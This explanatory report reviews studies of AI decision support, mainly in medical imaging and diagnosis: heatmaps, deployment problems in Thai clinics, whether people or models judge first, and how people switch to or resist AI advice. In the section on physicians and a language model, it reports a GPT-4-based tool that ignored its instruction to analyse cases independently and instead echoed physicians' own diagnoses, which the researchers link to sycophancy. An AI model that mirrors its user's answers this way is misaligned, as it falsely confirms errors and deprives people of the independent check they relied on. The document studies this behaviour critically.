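Assistance also added 10 to 30 seconds per image, according to Rory Sayres, quoted in a conference report by Nale (2018). A service that grades 400 photographs a day would therefore need between one and a little over three extra hours of a doctor's time each day. Grading became faster with practice in all three conditions, most sharply with heatmaps, so the lasting delay is probably smaller.

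### Heatmaps on healthy eyes

With heatmaps, the doctors chose the correct grade more often for eyes with retinopathy and less often for eyes without it (p = 0.006). The specificity figures may understate this harm, because grading a healthy eye as "mild" is a mistake but doesn't count as a false alarm when the threshold is "moderate or worse".

About 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, as is typical in screening, so a small loss on healthy eyes can cancel a larger gain on diseased ones. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report an earlier analysis with nine doctors. For diseased eyes, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with a heatmap as well, while the model alone scored 57.5%. Adding the heatmap therefore gained 4.6 points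 on 30% of the images, which would raise overall accuracy by about 1.4 points. A loss of 2 points on the other 70% would cancel that gain. Taly and colleagues found that heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the image was poor, or when doctors often missed a feature, such as scars from laser treatment. A service could therefore show heatmaps only in some of these cases, although nobody knows in advance which eyes are diseased.

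The way these heatmaps work helps to explain the harm. They came from integrated gradients, a form of feature attribution that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applied to retinal photographs with a black image as the starting point. The method changes the black image into the real photograph in small steps. At each step it measures how much the model's score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The attribution for pixel i is

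Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

where x is the photograph, b is the black image and F is the model's score for a given grade. Added together, the attributions equal F(x) − F(b), the difference between the scores for the photograph and the black image.

Suppose the model gives a healthy eye a 6% score for disease and the black image 1%. The method must divide the five-point difference among the pixels, even though the eye has no lesions. If the software scales the colours separately for each picture, the strongest pixels will look as bright as those in a diseased eye with a score of 95%. Explaining the "no retinopathy" score instead would not solve the problem, because the evidence for a healthy eye is the absence of lesions everywhere, which no single spot can show. A doctor who sees a highlighted spot may reasonably think it marks something wrong.

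The highlighted spot may also be an artefact of the photograph. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), a version of integrated gradients correctly marked the yellowish deposits in a diseased eye but also marked an overexposed patch on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A doctor can't just ignore highlights there, because new vessels on the disc are a sign of proliferative disease. On a healthy eye, an artefact like this could be the most prominent highlight in the heatmap.

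Practice may reduce the harm. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the readers in Sayres and colleagues' study graded healthy eyes too severely at first but did so less as they learned to use the heatmaps. It adds that different techniques can produce very different heatmaps, so what doctors learn from one may not carry over to another.

### A screening day in Thailand

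Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses in Thailand began using Google's tool. Over eight months the researchers visited 11 clinics, watched the nurses work and interviewed them.

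Before the tool arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and looked at the images herself. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity, so an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere, decided whether to refer the patient. The nurse emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and answers typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually heard back within days. A patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result.

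Nurses using the tool uploaded the photographs to a remote server, which was supposed to return a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic. Having a result during the visit gave nurses the confidence to refer some patients immediately. Nurses had also hoped to improve their own reading by comparing it with the tool's, and to use the results as evidence when doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told the researchers. A good heatmap might have helped with both by marking a lesion that the nurse could study or point out to a doctor.

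The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. The clinics' lighting was often bad, some cameras were old, and nurses had little time to position each patient. The nurses retook or edited rejected photographs, sometimes without success. If the tool still gave no result, the protocol required a referral to a specialist at another clinic on another day. A patient might then lose a day's work and pay for a journey, even when the nurse had seen nothing wrong in the photograph.

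Explaining the model's predictions couldn't have prevented this, because the software made no predictions for the images it rejected. A message about why it had rejected an image might have helped the nurse take a better one, but couldn't have improved the camera or the lighting. It also wouldn't have changed the rule that patients without a result had to be referred, or let the nurse override that rule.

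Accepting more images would also have been risky. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports an earlier test on stored images from Thailand's screening programme. Specialists reviewed a sample of photographs where the model and a human grader disagreed about whether the image was good enough to grade for retinopathy, and they agreed with the model 70.9% of the time. Those graders weren't the nurses from the field study, but the result suggests that people are sometimes wrong to think they can read a blurred photograph.

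The researchers changed the protocol instead, so the model could stay as strict as before. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists would review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and the patient would travel only if the specialists thought it necessary. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, which would save more time but depend on how well each nurse could read a poor image.

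Slow connections also delayed screening. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Mozannar (2022), in *Human-AI interaction*, a lecture on the deployment, describes a workload of 200 patients a day, who wait five hours for a 90-second eye exam. If a clinic photographs each eye once and uploads one image at a time, 200 patients need roughly seven to ten hours of uploading. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m. A heatmap would not have helped the patients in that queue. Running the software on a computer in the clinic would have removed the upload, and letting patients leave and receive results later would at least have shortened their wait.

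### Later trials and deployments

The model performed well in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients the Thai programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the tool's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Specificity was about 95% for both. However, the tool rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), and poor lighting and weak connections disrupted the work. A tool can therefore match specialists on the images it grades but still give many patients no result.

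Retinal Physician also describes a more recent randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone in the group screened by AI during an ordinary clinic visit completed the exam, compared with only 22% of the group referred to an eye-care provider. These rates may not apply to Thai adults, but they suggest that requiring a separate appointment elsewhere can mean that the exam never happens.

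By 2026 the technology had spread well beyond pilot projects. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that Google's model has provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, sometimes with a result in two minutes. Singapore uses another system nationally, and American regulators have cleared three. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, but most other established national and regional programmes in Europe have not widely adopted it.

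Products still differ widely, especially on healthy eyes. Retinal Physician summarises a 2025 evaluation of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of proliferative disease, close to or above the 96.4% human graders achieved. But the share of healthy patients they flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If England used such a system to decide which images human graders need to see, the best would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue and the worst only 26%.

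The English studies assume that a person grades every image the software flags, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a grader's time. In a clinic that refers every flagged patient directly, the same error could cost the patient a day's wages. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on the workflow in which the tool is used.

### Images graded and patients screened

The reading study measured how accurately eye doctors graded photographs that were already on their screens. The field study followed nurses and patients through the whole visit, including everything that could prevent a photograph from being graded. It had no comparison group and relied on observation and interviews, so its results don't show how many cases of disease the new workflow found or missed.

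As an invented example, suppose 100 people with disease that needs treatment come to a clinic. The tool rejects 20 people's photographs, and the protocol refers those people elsewhere, but only ten go. A specialist detects the disease in all ten. The clinic detects disease in 87.5% of the other 80, or 70 people, for a total of 80. Adding a heatmap that raises detection to 88.7%, as in the reading study, would find about one more. If specialists instead reviewed the 20 rejected photographs remotely and detected disease in 15 of them, the total would rise by five. The reading study could have measured the heatmap's contribution but not the specialists', because it counted only cases where someone had already obtained a photograph to grade.

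## Whether the person or the model judges first

In a two-step workflow, people make their own judgment before they see the model's prediction. This seems like an obvious safeguard against the anchoring that a one-step workflow encourages, because people can compare the prediction with their own opinion. If the two differ, they can switch when the prediction is better supported.

That last step is the weak point, because people who seldom change their minds tend to ignore good advice as well as bad. When the model is accurate, most of the advice they ignore is good.

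### X-rays in one step or two

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. A model estimated the likelihood of every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles and percentages together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers for each X-ray before seeing the model's output, and could then revise them. Neither group saw any explanation beyond the percentages, so the experiment varied only the order.

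The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model | 91% | 89% |
| Findings with a triangle marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the model was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
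| Images on which the model seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the answer key is most reliable.

The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. Estimates of 59% and 60% are nearly the same, but only a finding at 60% gets a triangle. The one-step group marked 20% of findings as present when the model's estimate was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. In the two-step group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. That group changed almost nothing after seeing the triangles, so most of its 15-point rise must come from what was visible in the X-rays. The one-step group's rise was 13 points larger, probably because that group saw the triangles earlier.

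Anchoring was weaker for findings that need immediate care, where the one-step group accepted 67% of the triangles and the two-step group accepted 65%. For all other findings, the one-step group accepted 76% and the two-step group accepted 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully at the urgent findings because a mistake there would have been more dangerous.

The groups had nearly the same overall accuracy, but that is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%, better than either group. The two rows that separate right advice from wrong advice are more informative. Seeing the model's output early raised accuracy by 2 points where the model was right and lowered it by 4 points where it was wrong. If those effects hold, early advice raises overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than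 two-thirds of the time, since 2 × ⅔ = 4 × ⅓. The model was right on 94% of all findings, which would make the net gain from early advice about 1.6 points. The standard errors are up to 4 points, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they illustrate how having people judge first can protect them from the model's errors and still lower their overall accuracy.

The two-step radiologists' final answers were almost the same as if they had never seen the model. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the model. Even if every change had been an improvement, accuracy would have risen by only 0.7 percentage points.

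The two-step group also asked for help less often when they reported a finding that the model had not flagged. They wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of these cases, compared with 11% in the one-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Disagreeing with the model seems to have made the one-step group doubt their findings, whereas the two-step group had already decided. This difference is uncertain because both groups asked for an opinion on only about 1% of all findings, and some radiologists never asked.

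Judging first did not take measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six. The two-step group still felt that the model slowed them down, and rated its help with speed 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group. The gaps could be larger or smaller in a clinic, because these radiologists had one image per animal and no medical history, and knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

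### Physicians and a language model

Another trial tested the order with doctors and a language model, and the doctors who judged first did change their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers out of 19 points without knowing which group they came from. The model was a customised GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken.

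In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary reference works and web searches, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model returned its own analysis and a written synthesis. The synthesis showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the model or both, and included a brief criticism of each. These physicians then had to decide whether to keep or revise their answers. For AI-first physicians, viewing a synthesis was optional.

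The AI-first group scored 85%. The AI-second physicians scored 75% on their first answers, using conventional resources, and 82% after using the AI. That rise includes any gain from looking at the case again.

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage that would still matter to patients.

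The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would directly affect a patient's care. These decisions were worth four of the 19 points, so the advantage is about a third of a point per case. This was one of four secondary outcomes, and with a p-value of 0.026 it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing all four. The researchers call the trial exploratory, and this result is a good reason to run a larger one.

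Neither order clearly beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues give the model's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, and the same mismatch appears in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The published paper also gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the mean. Synergy was negative by either figure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

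After seeing the model's analysis, the AI-second physicians scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lower in 8%. The veterinary radiologists hardly revised anything. The synthesis may explain part of the contrast, because it showed the physician each disagreement along with an argument. The task may also matter, because a physician can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting a mistake, while a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a decision.

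An earlier trial with the same cases found that ordinary access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their structured workflow for the better result. Their participants were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

### When the model has seen the person's answer

The X-ray model computed its output from the image alone, so what the radiologist had already written could not affect it. But a language model that receives the physician's answers along with the case can repeat them.

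Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case on its own before considering the physician's input. To check whether it did, they took 29 cases from each group, matched so that both sets contained the same patients, and compared the model's output with the answers that AI-second physicians had written. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen those answers and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

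This is anchoring in the opposite direction, with the person's first answer pulling the model's output towards it. The sample is small, and the researchers decided to look for the effect only after noticing it in the transcripts, but a jump from 3% to 48% on the same patients is hard to explain by chance. The researchers connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training on human ratings that reward agreement.

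The physician can easily overlook the damage because she sees only that the model agrees with her. If she has written down a wrong diagnosis and the model repeats it, she becomes more confident in it, when an independent analysis that omitted it would have given her a reason to reconsider. This repetition may also have limited the performance of the AI-second group, since a model adds less when it repeats a physician's own ideas.

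An instruction in the prompt did not prevent the physician's answers from affecting the model's analysis. The software could instead send the model only the case, save its analysis, and reveal the physician's answers only when it is time to compare the two. The physician could then still judge first.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking the person for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, intuitive decisions as people make them so that they think more carefully. Clinicians used the idea before AI advice became common. Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a request to rule out an alternative.

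Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions on 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the main source of carbohydrates on 75% of the meals. The experiment compared six conditions, and each participant worked under one or two of them:

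- no AI
- the suggestion and an explanation, shown immediately
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was uncertain
- the suggestion and explanation only after a click on a button
- the suggestion and explanation only after the participant had answered, with a chance to change the answer
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait

The last three are the forcing designs. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants went along with it 48% of the time in the forcing designs and 64% of the time when they saw its advice immediately. They found the correct ingredient in 27% of these cases with forcing and 8% with immediate advice. People without AI found it in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

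Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Participants picked the right ingredient for 57% of meals with forcing and 56% without it. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised the overall figure by nearly 5 points. But accuracy on the other meals, inferred from the averages, fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of that gain. Forcing apparently made people more sceptical of the AI but not much better at judging when to doubt it.

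Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task itself harder. They liked and trusted the system slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted it most did worst when it was wrong, so a team that chooses a design by asking users which one they prefer could pick the one that lets more errors through.

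The benefit also depended on people's "need for cognition", a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in the trait, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions on bad advice from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved about equally at the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

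The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a short wait. Prompting people to think also does not always help. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for diabetics, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with one of six additional kinds of support. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI asked reflective questions or when people were asked to enter their own confidence. Only 18 participants received each kind of support, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

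### How often people change their minds

Chen and colleagues' participants all answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, but this gave them little protection from bad advice. They abandoned a correct first answer 46% of the time when the AI then gave a wrong one, and corrected a wrong first answer 42% of the time when the AI was right.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person answered, saw a suggestion from a model that was right on 11 of 15 students, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

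People switched to the model's answer in 43% of disagreements. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the model's. Compared with no explanation, the text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 5, though both estimates are very imprecise. People switched more often with an explanation but were no better at choosing when to switch. Among people with no experience of AI who read the text, 77% switched when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong.

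Many participants hardly looked at the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received that explanation missed the instruction. The suggestion that came with it matched everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on the model's output when it agreed with them. People in a two-step workflow therefore give an explanation most of their attention when the model disagrees with them, and a designer could leave it out when the model agrees. Even when the model disagreed, people who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. Careful thought may have made them more attached to their answers, so a workflow that encourages it could also increase underreliance.

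People resisted the AI's advice more in a larger data set. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. When the AI was right and the person had been wrong, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, they gave up their answer 20% of the time.

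A simple formula turns such rates into a final score:

final score = own score + G × g − B × b

G is the number of cases in which only the model is right, and g is the share of them in which the person switches. B is the number in which only the person is right, and b is the share in which the person switches anyway. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person was right on 70 and the tool on 80. Only the tool was right on 22 cases, and only the person on 12. If the person in that example switched as often as people did in these studies, the results would be:

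| Switching rates from | Only the model right: switched | Only the person right: switched | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 48% | 34% | 76 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 75 |
| Chen and colleagues | 42% | 46% | 74 |

At the veterinary radiologists' rate of about 5%, the score would be 70.5. All these scores are higher than the person's score alone and lower than the tool's. A person who still accepted a fifth of the wrong advice would have to accept 56% of the right advice to match the tool's score of 80.

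The result changes if the numbers are swapped, so that the person alone gets 80 right and the tool gets 70. The score then falls to 78 at Spillner and colleagues' rates and stays just under 80 at the rates from the ten data sets. The radiologists' reluctance to revise would no longer lower the score. How much that reluctance matters depends on who is usually right when the person and the tool disagree. An institution can estimate this by recording unaided judgements on cases with known outcomes.

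### Doctors who did better by judging first

The strongest evidence for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (*Management Science*, 2025), an experiment in which physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who got AI advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who got it together with the clinical information, then those who got no advice. The physicians who judged first also examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

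The argument for judging first predicts this result, but the veterinary radiologists did not show it. The reasons given with the advice might account for the difference. A radiologist who has just marked a finding as absent learns little from a triangle and a percentage, whereas a physician who reads why the model favours another diagnosis can check that reasoning against the patient's symptoms. An explanation might therefore be more useful after a person has judged than before. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the order and the explanation with the same doctors and cases. Thinking aloud may also have made these physicians more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

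The difficulty of the case also seems to matter. *The Devil's Advocate* describes a randomised experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, both with the AI's answer shown from the start and with it shown only after they had made their own judgement. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make results worse on difficult ones. The proposed reason is professional identity. Experts who have committed to a diagnosis may see the AI's disagreement as a challenge to their authority and resist it, especially if they are senior. Seeing the AI's answer at the start caused less resistance but carried a risk of automation bias on simpler cases.

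If that pattern holds more widely, judging first may lead experts to reject the model's advice on difficult cases, where a second opinion is most valuable.

Doctors who see a model's opinion before forming their own do not always defer to it. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) tested AI as the first reader. Four radiologists read second, after seeing the opinion of either an AI product or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers' greater scepticism was not enough to make up for this. In a normal screening population, the AI-first workflow would have called back an estimated 20.8% of women for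 further tests, compared with 16.8% when a human read first.

### Leaving disagreements to someone else

If people who judge first revise their answers badly after seeing the model's, a workflow can leave out the revision step. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's advice, decides between them.

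The researchers simulated this using data from the ten earlier studies, pairing every unaided person with every other. In all ten data sets, the method was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In four of the data sets, some people had also received explanations with the advice. The separate judgements did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance.

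When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases, about twice as often as people who had to overrule themselves. In the example of 100 cases, that would give a score of about 79, compared with 75 for the same people receiving advice.

The tie-breakers caught fewer of the AI's errors, rejecting its wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own correct answers. People and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, so a second person may well make the same mistake as the AI. The method performed better overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. It would be a poor choice where the AI's mistakes are rare but have severe consequences.

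This workflow also needs more staff, because a second person has to decide when the first person and the AI disagree. That happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The comparison was with one person who had the AI's advice but worked alone, so some of the advantage may come from having a second person. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else looks at the case. The results also come from recombining old data, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew that the AI or a colleague would check their work.

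### Choosing the order

Showing the prediction at once makes most sense when the model is clearly more accurate than the staff, its mistakes are easy to correct, and people would otherwise ignore it. Minor findings on X-rays fit this description. Several of the veterinary radiologists said the model helped most with findings they might otherwise have missed and that mattered little to treatment. Showing the prediction at once may also make sense for a senior specialist's difficult cases, if the physiatrists' resistance is typical.

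Letting the person judge first is better when staff are at least as accurate as the model, or when they have information it lacks, such as how a patient looked that morning. It is also better when the model's errors are dangerous and people can recognise them only if they have already judged the case themselves. If the model's answer then differs from the person's, it should come with reasons, and someone should have to respond to them. Otherwise the person's first answer is likely to become the final one, as it did for the radiologists.

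In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were hardly anchored by the model's predictions on critical findings, so holding back the prediction only for those findings would have achieved little. The researchers suggest keeping the one-step order, but a radiologist who disagrees with a high-confidence prediction about a critical finding could have to write down the reason or ask a colleague. A tool can also use a second-look prompt, which interrupts people after they have judged only if the model's prediction differs strongly from their judgment.

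Even an institution that normally shows staff the model's prediction immediately has a reason to make them judge first on a random sample of cases. Their unaided answers would show how much they rely on the tool and whether they are still good at the task without it.

The order may also matter in court. In an interview with AJMC (2026), the researcher Bernstein discussed a study of jurors' reactions to AI-assisted radiology. Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's feedback. A hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer that radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the feedback, even where a single reading would find more disease.

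## Showing several predictions side by side

A tool that shows one prediction leaves a doubtful user with two choices, accepting it or rejecting it. Adding something to compare it with might help the user choose better. Four designs that do this are easy to confuse, although they give the user different information. For a patient who is short of breath, the screen could show:

- several answers from one model, such as pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, a format that design guidance calls an N-best list
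- answers from several models, or from one model that has assessed the X-ray and the blood tests separately
- evidence for and against each diagnosis, with no recommendation
- how often the model was right about similar patients in the past

An N-best list shows a doctor which other diagnoses the model rates as plausible. Separate answers show her whether different sources agree. Evidence for and against a diagnosis lets her examine it even if the model rates it as unlikely. The record on similar patients offers no alternative diagnosis, but it helps her judge how far to trust the one on the screen.

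### One verdict or three

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to decide whether the prices in used-car adverts were reasonable or too high. All had bought or evaluated a used car before, but none did so professionally. Each person judged 16 cars from their photographs, specifications and asking prices. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers.

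GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed every advert three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Sixty people saw each of these displays:

- the overall verdict
- the overall verdict, the photo verdict and the specification verdict
- the overall verdict with a short written explanation
- all three verdicts, each with its own explanation

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both where the photo and specification verdicts agreed and where they conflicted. Agreement therefore didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right. If showing it changed people's decisions, they were wrongly treating it as evidence of the AI's accuracy.

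| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Three verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Three verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions. Explanations raised that share by 2.1 points when people saw one verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw three. Showing three verdicts instead of one raised it by 1.4 points without explanations and by 3.0 points with them, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

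People can make more correct decisions without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. In this experiment,

correct decisions = 0.75 × F + 0.25 × O

where F is the share of right advice that people follow and O is the share of wrong advice that they override. If people agree with the AI 10 points more often without looking at the cars any more closely, F rises by 10 points and O falls by 10. Their score then rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. This is very close to the difference between the plainest display and the fullest one, where F rose by 9.6 points, O fell by 8.4 and the score rose by 5.1. If the AI had been right on only 40% of the cars, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score by about a point. And someone who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 75%, eight points more than the best group.

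The effect of explanations alone is harder to interpret. Averaged over both displays, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no clear change. These results don't establish that explanations made only good advice more convincing. Agreement rose by 4.7 points when the advice was right and 2.3 points when it was wrong, and the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4).

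Wrong advice also appeared on only a quarter of the cars, so its effects are harder to detect. The experiment would probably have missed a drop in overriding even of the full 4.7 points. The results are consistent with explanations making people slightly more likely to agree with whatever the AI recommended, but they don't rule out a small improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

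Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdict based on the photographs agreed with the one based on the specifications. For those cars, people followed more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although the same model had produced both verdicts and could have made the same mistake twice.

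When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People followed about 69% of right advice and overrode 46–47% of wrong advice, whether or not they could see the conflict. Ignoring the conflict was reasonable here, since the AI was no less accurate on those cars. In a real tool, conflict between data sources may well be a warning sign, but these participants couldn't find out whether it was, because nobody told them what a conflict meant or whether their answers were correct. The explanations didn't help either, because each separate one covered only its own kind of data, and the researchers had kept any mention of a conflict out of the overall one.

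### Second opinions and dissent

An opinion from a different source is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people classified 20 film reviews as positive or negative with advice from a model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the model's advice either alone or with another online worker's answer. The other workers agreed with the model 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

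The second opinions made people follow the model less, whether it was right or wrong. Even with the workers who agreed with the model most often, people accepted wrong advice 12 points less often and right advice 6 points less often. Because right advice was three times as common, the net effect was a loss of about 1.6 points of accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

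The second opinions were often wrong, which explains much of this. The agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed with the model most often were right on about 72% of the reviews, while those who agreed least often were right on only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Even when one of the better workers contradicted the model, the model was right 57% of the time, so someone who rejected its advice at every disagreement would usually have rejected a correct answer.

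In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinions came from another AI model. The opinions were the same, and the label made no significant difference, so people apparently reacted to the disagreement rather than its source.

A third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could request a second opinion. Only about a third of the people with that option ever used it. Among the 31 who requested opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the model, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This evidence is promising but weak, because people chose whether to ask and the researchers could match them only on recorded characteristics. Across everyone who had the option, underreliance still increased.

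Disagreement among the predictions reduced reliance in these experiments but had no effect on the used-car buyers, possibly because the buyers also saw an overall verdict that resolved the conflict for them.

A second opinion can also come with its own reasons. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was right on 12 of them. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second group also saw highlights on the words that supported it. A third group saw the prediction and highlights, then a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The fourth group saw which words the first model treated as signs of a genuine review and which as signs of a fake one.

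Showing a second model's explanation reduced overreliance compared with showing a single explanation, and accuracy did not change significantly. It also reduced overreliance more than showing the first model's evidence for and against its own prediction. People may take an objection more seriously when it comes with a different prediction than when a model lists it alongside its own prediction.

However, the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, which made up 10% of those they had tested. This group therefore saw a dissenting prediction every time, so the presence of dissent couldn't help people work out which predictions were wrong. In daily use, dissent would be rarer and might be more informative.

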